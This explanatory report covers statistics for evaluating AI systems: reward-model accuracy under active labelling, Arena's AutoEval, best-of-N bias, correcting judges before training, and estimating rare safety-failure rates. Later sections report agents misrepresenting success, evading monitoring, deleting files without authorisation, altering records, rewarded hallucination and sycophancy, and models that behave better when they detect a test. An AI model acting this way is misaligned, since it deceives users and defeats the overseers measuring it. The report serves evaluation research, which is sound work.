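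*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to check these scores against human votes. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the answer people chose has the higher score. If the probabilities are well calibrated, then among pairs where the formula gives one answer a 70% chance, people choose that answer about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so always predicting 50% gives 0.25 and perfect predictions give 0. An evaluator can also rank language models by their rewards and compare the result with a ranking from human votes.

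### Accuracy on actively chosen labels

Developers often choose training labels actively, because a reward model learns little from votes it can already predict. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of easy pairs, which make up 80% of normal use, and on 60% of close pairs, which make up the rest. Its accuracy in normal use is 84%. If active learning selects close pairs for 750 of 1,000 labels, the raw accuracy on all 1,000 is only 67.5%.

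Weighting each group by its share of normal use brings the estimate back to 84%, but the standard error is larger than if the examples to label had been chosen at random.

| How the 1,000 labels were chosen | Easy pairs | Close pairs | Raw accuracy | Standard error of the 84% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 250 | 750 | 67.5% | 1.56 points |
| At random | about 800 | about 200 | 84% | 1.16 points |
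| Best split for this estimate | 710 | 290 | 81.3% | 1.07 points |

The 1,000 actively chosen labels measure accuracy only about as precisely as 550 random ones would. Most of the uncertainty comes from the easy pairs, which make up most of normal use but have only 250 labels. Active learning made a close pair 12 times as likely to get a label as an easy one, while the best split for measuring accuracy would make it 1.6 times as likely.

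Raw accuracy can also rank two reward models in the wrong order. A second model that is right on 86% of easy pairs and 66% of close ones has an accuracy of 82% in normal use, two points below the original. On the actively chosen labels, it would score 71% and appear better than the original.

Active selection affects calibration less. If the developer chose pairs only by their predicted probability, people still agree with a well-calibrated 60% prediction 60% of the time, however many such pairs there are. The average Brier score still rises, in this example from 0.12 in normal use to 0.20 on the active labels. If the developer also used other information, such as disagreement between several reward models, the calibration figures can be wrong too.

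Weighting can't help if the reward model learned from the same labels that the developer uses to test it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) avoids this by keeping 1,000 test prompts apart from the pool of training pairs. In its test, the trained reward model picks the best of eight answers to each prompt. Two other reward models then judge the picks, so the results measure agreement with those models and not directly with people.

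### Choosing labels to estimate accuracy

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, choose labels to make an estimate precise instead of to train a model. For reward model accuracy, their estimate is the average over all n pairs, labelled or not, of

f + 1{labelled} × (Y − f) / π

Y is 1 if the reward model agrees with the human label and 0 otherwise, f is the predicted chance that it agrees, and π is the probability of labelling the pair. This is the augmented weighting from bandit experiments again. The variance of the estimate is

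(1/n) × (variance of Y + average of (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1))

For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected value of (Y − f)². In the example, that root is 0.30 for easy pairs and 0.49 for close ones, so in the best split π is 1.6 times as high for close pairs as for easy ones. With 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.08 points.

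The developer has to guess these errors before seeing the labels. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This comes to 0.2 for easy pairs and 0.8 for close ones, so close pairs would be four times as likely to get a label. The standard error would then be 1.17 points, no better than from labeling randomly chosen pairs.

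Zrnic and Candès address this by mixing the rule with uniform sampling. In the example, a mixture with 70% uniform sampling gives exactly the best split. Developers can choose the uniform share using old labelled data, and Zrnic and Candès use 50% by default when labels arrive one at a time.

Mixing also limits the damage from overconfidence. Suppose the reward model is 99% confident about a pair, so the pair has only a 1% chance of being labelled. A single human label showing that the model was wrong lowers the accuracy estimate for the whole pool of 10,000 by about a percentage point.

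Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a 2020 survey of Americans' opinions of the presidential candidates' post-election messages. Its 90% intervals had correct coverage. For approval of Joe Biden's messages, the method needed over 85% fewer labels than a survey without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than uniform sampling with the same predictions. If the survey without predictions needed 1,000 labels, uniform sampling with predictions would need about 200, and active sampling with predictions would need about 150.

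When the predictor was trained on data from only ten people, active sampling could do worse than uniform sampling. Retraining the predictor as answers arrived fixed this and required 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform sampling. The intervals remain valid because each label corrects only a prediction made before the label was known. But a developer can't retrain the reward model under test in the same way, because its final version would have been trained on the test labels.

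Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimate how far to move from active towards uniform sampling, and allow for mistakes in the estimated errors. With accurate error estimates and large samples, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one from either kind of sampling alone. On the same survey with a poorly trained predictor, active sampling was less precise than uniform sampling, and the robust version was more precise than both. Intervals from all three methods had the intended 90% coverage, so the poor uncertainty scores reduced precision without invalidating the intervals.

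### When automatic ratings also cost money

Zrnic and Candès take the number of items and the label budget as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also calculate how many items to rate at all, given the prices of an automatic rating and a human one. If every item has the same chance of getting a human label, the best chance is

p = √( (c / C) × E / (V − E) )

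Here c is the cost of an automatic rating, C is the cost of a human rating, E is the automatic rater's mean squared error, and V is the variance of the human ratings. If E is close to or above V, the automatic rater doesn't help, and humans should label every item. The table shows the results for an evenly matched pair of models (V = 0.25) when a human label costs 100 times as much as an automatic one.

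| Automatic rater's squared error | Share of items with a human label | Cost compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8% | 50% |
| 0.16 | 13% | 74% |
| 0.24 | 49% | 100% |

The active version selects each item for human labeling with probability proportional to the square root of the automatic rater's expected squared error on that item. Items above a certain level of uncertainty always get a human label.

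Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 on 1,073 Arena comparisons. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the active version needed about 40% of the budget required by the expensive rater alone. On only the easiest and hardest quarters of the data, it needed about 50%. The "expensive" labels came from repeated judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash, not from people, which probably made them easier for another language model to predict.

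The settings for those results came from comparisons of other models. The gains were smaller when the researchers instead used 200 labels to estimate the settings. On the full Arena data, the active version was only slightly better than the fixed rate, because the automatic rater's estimated uncertainty varied little between comparisons. A developer without reliable uncertainty estimates can use the fixed rate and still get most of the benefit.

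### How AutoEval replaces votes

All these designs keep some human labels to correct the automatic ones. AutoEval, which Arena launched on 30 July 2026 according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), scores a new model before any people have voted on it. Arena describes four steps:

1. Sample real prompts and answers from the live site.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Score both answers with a reward model and turn the gap into a probability, which counts as a fractional vote.
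4. Combine these votes with the human votes on other models and calculate the new model's score with the usual ranking method.

This takes less than an hour, while human votes take days. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

Arena trained the reward model on millions of its votes. It reports that the text version predicts human preferences 8% to 10% more accurately than leading language models used as judges, including GPT-5. To test the whole procedure, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released after that. Votes on those models could not have influenced their automatic scores, so this is a much better test than a random split of old votes.

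AutoEval's rank correlation with the live leaderboard was above 0.98, and most of its scores were well inside the live scores' confidence intervals. In Arena's pairwise check of more than 40 models, AutoEval ordered over 90% of pairs correctly when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every pair when they differed by more than 15. A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of the time, so this is strong evidence for using AutoEval as Arena suggests, to choose a few promising models for a full evaluation.

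### What a rank correlation of 0.98 leaves open

A high rank correlation can hide large errors for a few models. Spearman's coefficient, the usual measure, is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. With 40 models, one of them could be ten places too high, with the rest in the right order, and the coefficient would still be 0.99. If every group of four neighbours were in exactly the reverse order, it would be 0.98.

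Arena's pairwise test makes large errors of this kind unlikely for the models it covered, but it is less informative about models with similar scores. Arena points out that people's votes can't reliably separate models within 5 points of each other either, and it gives no accuracy figure for gaps between 5 and 10 points. Developers comparing two versions of one model will often see gaps this small.

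A later model could also have a style that the reward model misjudges. The test covered about three months of releases, and Arena says that users' preferences keep changing and that differences between new models are becoming harder to see. Other automatic judges have shown this kind of bias. In September 2026, Arena reported that language models used as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Arena's reward model learned from human votes, so it needn't share this bias, but a bias that affects one developer would barely change an average over 40 models.

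More prompts would not remove the reward model's bias. Suppose it overstates a new model's win rate against equally good opponents by two percentage points, which adds 14 points to the new model's score. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is at most half a percentage point, so an interval calculated from the automatic votes alone would probably exclude the true win rate. PP-Rank would use human votes to estimate the bias and subtract it. If the reward model's Brier score is 0.20, estimating the bias with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,000 human votes on the new model.

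The training votes are also sampled unevenly, because Arena shows the best models more often. This doesn't change which of two given answers a voter prefers, so it doesn't necessarily make the reward model's predictions wrong. But the reward model trains on more battles between leading models, and its average accuracy on Arena votes gives those battles more weight. Frick and colleagues built their test set from 16,038 Arena votes, sampling battles so that 20 models appeared equally often. Arena could do the same, or report accuracy separately for leading models, weaker models and close pairs.

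The hardest case for AutoEval is a model trained to score well on a similar reward model. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators partly on a reward learned from 5 million of its own votes, which moved one of them to second place on the live leaderboard. Human votes decide that leaderboard, so the improvement was real. An automatic score from a related reward model would have been much weaker evidence, because the training could also have raised that score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

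### Answers picked for a high reward

Selecting answers by their reward makes the reward less trustworthy, even without training. In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If the rewards are partly random, the highest one is too high on average, as is the top score among ten private variants.

Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study judges that can give the same answer a different score each time. If every answer has three scores, their method picks the winner with two and measures its reward with the third. It does this with each score held back in turn and averages the results. The average is an unbiased estimate of the winner's reward when a developer picks with two scores. If the developer picks with all three, they prove that no calculation from those scores can be unbiased for every kind of score.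 The developer can instead pick with all three and then measure the winner's reward with a fourth score.

For one prompt, the unbiased method can have a larger typical error. With two equally good answers and four scores for each, its error is about 0.60 standard deviations of a single score, compared with 0.50 for reporting the higher average. But the higher average is too high by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Using more prompts doesn't reduce this bias, but it does reduce the unbiased method's typical error, which falls to about 0.02 standard deviations with 1,000 prompts.

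A fresh score removes luck from the estimate, but it comes from the same judge. If that judge systematically overrates answers with invented facts, it will probably give a selected answer that contains them a high score again. Detecting this bias requires fresh human labels on the selected answers or a reliable test of correctness.

Good accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't rule it out either. As Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain, the winner comes almost entirely from the top of the reward scores. The expected quality of the winner among N answers is

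∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

where Q(u) is the average true quality of answers whose reward is higher than a share u of all answers. With N = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1%. Suppose 80% of answers are correct, except in the top 1% of scores, where only 20% are. A random sample would show an average of 79.4%, and a sample of 500 would contain only about five answers from the top 1%. But the winner among 100 answers comes from that group 63% of the time, so it is correct only 42% of the time.

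Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all in programming, the eighth of answers that the reward model scored highest were correct less often than the average answer. Choosing the program that one reward model, Starling-7B, scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, reduced correctness by 16.5 percentage points.

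The developer would have caught most of these failures by checking ordinary accuracy separately for programming. Pairwise accuracy on the same task was almost as good as a measure of quality among the top scores at predicting where limiting N would help. In the tests by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2-7B, another of the reward models that failed, preferred the correct answer 60% of the time on average over five tasks, but only 44% of the time in programming.

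Other evidence on whether reward model benchmarks predict practical results is mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores give a strong signal for best-of-N selection, but that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with results after best-of-N selection and after training. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. All are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison used only six reward models, so the figures are very rough.

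The same mistake is common outside language models. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed papers that use a prediction model to optimise decisions. Eleven of them (21%) tested the model's predictions on held-out data but used the original model's estimates to report the gains from the new decisions. The paper also shows that neither accuracy nor calibration is enough to rule out false gains in this situation.

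### Labelling what training will favour

Training can make a rare mistake common. In a standard idealised description, training against a judge's reward r multiplies each output's probability by e^(βr) and rescales the total to one, where β measures how strongly training favours high reward. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs contain a mistake that the judge overrates by 1, and β is 4. Training multiplies the odds of such an output by about 55, which raises its share of outputs to 36%. A hundred labels on outputs from before training would include about one example of the mistake.

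Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, therefore label outputs that training is likely to favour. They train a trial model against the current judge and sample its outputs, giving extra weight to the rarer ones. They use the labels to correct the judge, then restart from the original model for the final training. Their bound on the possible loss depends on how much larger an output's probability could be after training than its probability of being labelled.

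The method assumes that the judge's errors are limited in size, which a developer usually can't verify. It still had large effects in two experiments. In one, a language model learned to write medical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs such as blood pressure, even when the model had made them up. The researchers corrected the judge's instructions using just eight labelled notes. The table shows the results after 128 training steps, averaged over three runs.

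| Model | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with notes that training would favour | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The judge's completeness score rose for both trained models, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the problem. GPT-5.6 Terra, not doctors, rated the quality, so those ratings could also contain errors.

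In the other experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model's error rate was 3.1% before optimisation and 37.7% after optimisation against the uncorrected judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels chosen by the new method reduced it to 2.1%. The researchers calculated the effect of training exactly instead of training a model, which isolates the effect of the labels but makes the task simpler than real training.

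Labels chosen this way are for correcting the judge and don't by themselves measure how good the final model is. To measure that, the developer needs a random sample of the final model's outputs, labelled after training. The sample needn't be large when the failure is this common. A doctor checking 100 random notes from each trained model would expect to find several invented vital signs in about 20 notes from one model and in about 1 note from the other.

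## Safety evaluations: failure rates when testers search for failures

Many failures that worry safety testers are so rare that a random sample of ordinary use would probably contain none. Testers therefore search for them by trying many kinds of request, dropping those the model handles well and following up on those that cause problems.

An evaluator may want to know whether a failure exists, how often it happens in a stated population of uses, or whether its rate is below some limit. Searching is a good way to show that a failure exists, because one confirmed example is enough. But the search's hit rate, the share of tries that produce a failure, does not estimate how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

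Suppose a model fails on 20% of requests of one unusual kind, which makes up 0.05% of ordinary use, and never fails otherwise. Its failure rate in ordinary use is 0.01%. Two testers get 200 tries each. One finds the weakness after 20 tries, uses the other 180 on it, and gets failures on about 18% of all 200 tries. The other finds it after 150 tries, uses the remaining 50 on it, and gets failures on about 5%. The difference comes entirely from how soon each tester found the weakness.

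*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a public competition to make AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, break their rules. Participants succeeded against all 50 agents, in about 4% of chats. Because these participants were trying to cause failures, estimating the rate in ordinary use would require knowing how many ordinary users try to do so and how skilled they are.

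Failures that testers find by searching are still useful for deciding what to count. To let evaluators measure similar failures afterwards, Anthropic published case studies of agents that altered records or hid a code change. Estimating how often such failures occur requires a fresh random sample of uses. The examples found in the search can't count towards the rate, just as the votes used to pick a private variant shouldn't count towards its score.

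### What an adaptive audit can test

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, found that an auditor who chooses every case based on earlier results can test the hypothesis that the model performs well enough in every group of uses above a certain size. The auditor cannot test hypotheses about average performance this way.

For example, suppose the auditor tests the hypothesis that the model succeeds at least 90% of the time in every group that makes up at least 1% of use. The auditor bets that the success rate in the chosen groups is only 70%. Each failure multiplies the wealth by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each success by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the hypothesis is true, the expected multiplier is at most 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so the bet is not favourable whichever groups the auditor chooses. Five failures in 14 cases bring the wealth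 to about 25, above the usual threshold of 20, so the auditor can conclude that the success rate in some such group is below 90%. Zhou and colleagues report reaching conclusions with as few as 20 observations.

The auditor can switch groups at any time, but has to draw each case at random from the chosen group. If the model fails on a prompt that someone wrote by hand to make it fail, that shows only that the model fails on that prompt.

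A passed audit is harder to interpret than a failed one. Zhou and colleagues test the opposite hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will settle on failing groups within a set budget. Rejecting it means that the model passed this particular audit. They prove that, as the budget grows without limit, passing also means that no failing group exists, provided the strategy would be certain to find one eventually. This guarantee doesn't apply to strategies without that certainty, and under any strategy it excludes groups below the minimum size.

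The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for research sabotage by three Anthropic models and found none. It called this encouraging initial evidence, but noted that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when confident of success.

### Retesting until the model passes

To show that a failure rate is below a limit, a developer needs to test random prompts and report every prompt tested. Suppose the limit is 1% and a model passes if it has no failures on 100 random prompts. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer can retest it with new prompts after a failed test, up to three tests in all, the chance of a pass rises to 75%. If the developer instead tests ten equally unsafe variants once each, the chance that at least one passes is 99%. After any pass, the developer can truthfully report 100 random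 prompts with no failures, even if earlier tests or other variants failed.

Reusing the same prompts is worse. If the developer trains the model to handle the one prompt it failed, the model can pass the next run while its failure rate on other prompts stays at 1%.

The number of clean prompts needed is the smallest n for which

(1 − limit)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 1%, n is 299. Here, 95% confidence means that a model whose failure rate is at or above the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same n, so a limit of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million.

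The developer has to set the number of prompts at 299 before testing starts. A test that allows one failure needs 473 prompts. If the developer starts with 299 and continues to 473 when exactly one of them fails, a model with a 1% failure rate would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### A test that can recover from a failure

An e-process lets the developer continue after a failure without breaking the guarantee. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes this kind of bet for the hypothesis that a system's risk exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1%, each prompt multiplies the wealth by

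1 + λ × (0.01 − failure)

where failure is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. With λ = 0.5, a clean prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.005 and a failure by 0.505. If the true rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

Without any failures, the wealth reaches 20 after 601 prompts, about twice as many as the fixed test requires. Each failure means the developer needs another 137 clean prompts, but it doesn't end the test.

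| True failure rate | Chance that 299 prompts are all clean | Prompts the bet typically needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 601 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 700 |
| 0.2% | 55% | 830 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 1,900 |
| 0.8% | 9% | Usually never reaches 20 |

All of these models have failure rates below the limit. The fixed test rejects most of those that fail 0.5% of the time, but the betting test would eventually pass nearly all of them.

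The fixed test is the same bet at the largest possible stake, λ = 1/0.99. At that stake, a clean prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.0101 and a failure reduces it to zero, so the wealth reaches 20 after exactly 299 clean prompts. The smaller stake requires 302 more clean prompts, but it allows the wealth to recover after a failure. A developer who starts again with 1 unit after the wealth reaches zero is retesting until the model passes, and loses the guarantee.

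The bet is valid only if each prompt is at least as likely to cause a failure as a random prompt from the population. A record with no failures is therefore still valid evidence if testers choose prompts that really are riskier. But if they choose prompts that only look risky, or avoid topics on which the model has failed, the wealth can grow even when the failure rate is above the limit.

### Drawing risky prompts more often

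For very rare failures, random testing wastes nearly all its prompts. Importance sampling draws risky inputs more often than they occur in use, and corrects for this with a form of inverse probability weighting:

weight = share of real use / share of the test

Suppose risky requests make up 1% of use and the model fails on 5% of them, but never fails elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 0.05%. A random sample of 1,000 prompts contains no failure 61% of the time. If the evaluator instead makes 900 of the 1,000 prompts risky requests, the model will fail on about 45 of them. Each risky prompt has a weight of 0.01/0.9 = 0.011, so the estimate is 45 × 0.011 / 1,000, or 0.05%. Its standard error is about 0.007 percentage points, and random sampling would need nearly 100,000 prompts to match that.

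Each ordinary prompt has a weight of 0.99/0.1 = 9.9, which can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the evaluator is mistaken about these prompts, and the model also fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests. The true overall failure rate is then 0.15%. In 90% of evaluations, the model fails on none of the 100 ordinary prompts, and the evaluator reports about 0.05%, with a narrow interval that excludes the true rate. In most of the remaining evaluations, the model fails on one ordinary prompt, which adds 9.9/1,000 and raises the estimate to about 1%. These errors cancel out on average, so the estimator is unbiased even though nearly every individual estimate is far from the true rate.

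One check is to calculate the effective sample size, (Σ weight)² / Σ weight², which is about 102 in this example although the evaluator tested 1,000 prompts. Another is to calculate how much a single failure in the most heavily weighted group would change the estimate. The evaluator can also apply the zero-failure formula to each group separately. Ordinary prompts make up 99% of use, and 100 of them without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3% for that group. A cautious upper limit for the overall rate is therefore also about 3%, much higher than the narrow interval's limit of 0.064%. Shifting more of the test to ordinary prompts lowers this cautious limit.

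Importance sampling can't account for a kind of use that the test leaves out, because there are no results to weight. The evaluator must also know how common each kind of request is and how likely the test was to draw it. A tester who invents prompts and follows hunches can supply neither number, so the method can't turn an ordinary red-team hit rate into a failure rate. It is better suited to stored conversations, where a developer can label a random fraction of the suspicious ones and a smaller random fraction of the rest.

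### Five tries at the same request

Arena published its first agent safety leaderboard on 3 December 2026. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests about hacking, fraud and privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Fifteen open-weight models each tried every request five times in an environment cut off from the internet, and other models judged whether they had helped.

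On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs on requests that a model should refuse. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. If the 735 requests were all the dangerous ones in the 180,000 conversations, a 15% compliance rate would mean about six cases per 10,000 conversations. If Arena picked only some of the dangerous requests, the rate per conversation would be higher.

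On average, models complied with 28.8% of requests at least once in five tries, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3%. If each of that model's runs had an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, the figure would be 95% (1 − 0.558⁵). The model must therefore comply with some requests nearly every time and refuse others nearly every time. Five runs of one request are less informative than single runs of five different requests, so the model's 3,675 runs carry as much information as between 735 and 3,675 independent ones. An interval that treats all 3,675 as independent would be too narrow.

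The rate per run applies to someone who asks once, and the rate over five tries applies to someone who keeps asking, so neither percentage is more correct than the other. A developer who compares one model's single-run rate with another's five-try rate would get a meaningless ranking.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In 29.5% of cases, a model took an action before finally refusing. A judge that read only the final answer would have missed the action.

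### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

A model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that a small test is unlikely to produce. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then forecast how high the largest of these probabilities will be among many more queries.

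Their method assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities follow a pattern from extreme value theory. If p is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then −log p falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 6.1 and 4.1, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 will exceed about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 will exceed about 1 in 60. The researchers fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the test.

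The forecasts were tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models. When 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

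Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment shows the behaviour:

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. With 500,000 queries at one in a million each, the chance is 39%, although no single query looks risky. For this quantity, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, against about 300 for the simpler method.

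Most of these experiments compute the probability of one specific answer directly from the model. Measuring how often a model gives any harmful answer requires repeated sampling, which takes much more computation. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku did this with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. Three quarters of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by using importance sampling for answers that are likely to be harmful, or by stopping sampling for queries that are unlikely to rank among the highest, but they leave both to future work.

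The winner's curse applies here too. If 1,000 queries each had a 1% probability of producing a failure, and testers sampled 100 answers to each, the highest observed failure rate would typically be 5% or 6%. Testers therefore need fresh answers to estimate the failure rates of the top queries.

The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same population as the test queries. People who adapt their requests to the model's answers would break this assumption. Jones and colleagues compare forecasting with searching directly for failures. A direct search can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice, or miss a common failure by looking in the wrong place.

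### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, counts failures in ordinary use rather than failures found by testers searching for them. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. The failures include unauthorised actions, such as deleting files, and claims to have made checks that never took place. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models.

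A comparison of models by failure rate depends on which sessions each model handled. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. The models had worked on different, non-random subsets of sessions, so these data are a poor basis for ranking them. Suppose model A fails on 1% of easy tasks and 4% of hard ones, and model B fails on 2% and 6%. If 80% of A's tasks are hard and 80% of B's are easy, A fails on 3.4% of its tasks and B on 2.8%, although A fails less often on both kinds.

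Random assignment prevents bias from users choosing different models for different work. Arena (2026) draws a model at random for each session in Agent Arena, its leaderboard of agents' performance, then weights the results by the sampling probabilities and reports 95% intervals. It compares each model with a fixed baseline, typically an even mixture of the models, and gives recent sessions more weight. The Alignment Index also avoids this bias if it assigns sessions in the same way.

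An index of this kind also depends on how software detects failures. Four days after the launch, Arena changed a different measure, of how agents handle command-line errors. Fixed rules had flagged some correct tests as failures and missed some hidden errors, so Arena replaced them with a language-model judge. Arena also began to count failures per command. The old score had covered only sessions in which something went wrong, so a model got no credit for making no mistakes. The two changes shifted many models' scores, although the models themselves had not changed.

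Even a fairly accurate detector distorts small failure rates. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions. A model that fails in 2% of sessions would then have a measured rate of 2.6%, and one that fails in 1% would have a measured rate of 1.8%, so the measured rates differ by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. People could check random samples of both flagged and unflagged sessions and use the results to correct the rates, much as PP-Rank uses votes to correct its judge.

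With 27 models, 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 per model. A 2% failure rate would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point if the sessions were independent. Repeated sessions by the same user would widen that margin. No failures in 3,300 sessions would show only that the rate was below about 0.09%, so the sample is too small to detect a disaster that happens once in a million sessions.

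The rates apply to the tasks that Arena's users bring, at the time they bring them. A company that lets an agent manage its payroll has different tasks and can't assume the same failure rate. The 15% from Arena's safety leaderboard applies to a third population, a selected set of dangerous requests, so subtracting one leaderboard's rates from the other's wouldn't give a developer any useful information.

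### When a model behaves differently in a test

The calculations for planned tests all assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. Suppose a model detects 95% of test prompts and never fails on those, but fails on 5% of the prompts it classifies as real. Its failure rate in the test is 0.25%, so it has a 47% chance of completing 299 prompts without a failure. In use, it fails 5% of the time. Importance weights, e-processes and larger samples would all estimate the 0.25% more precisely without revealing the 5% failure rate in use.

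Models can also do worse in safety evaluations than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing shifted success rates substantially, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted them in opposite directions. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the gap by assuming that test results are always too good.

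OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and adversarial audits. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and monitoring avoids much of this problem because real sessions contain fewer signs of one. However, an agent that hides its failures from users may also hide them from the monitor. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to directly track the gap between behavior in evaluations and in real use. This requires comparable decisions from real use, which a developer doesn't have before release and may never have for the rarest failures.
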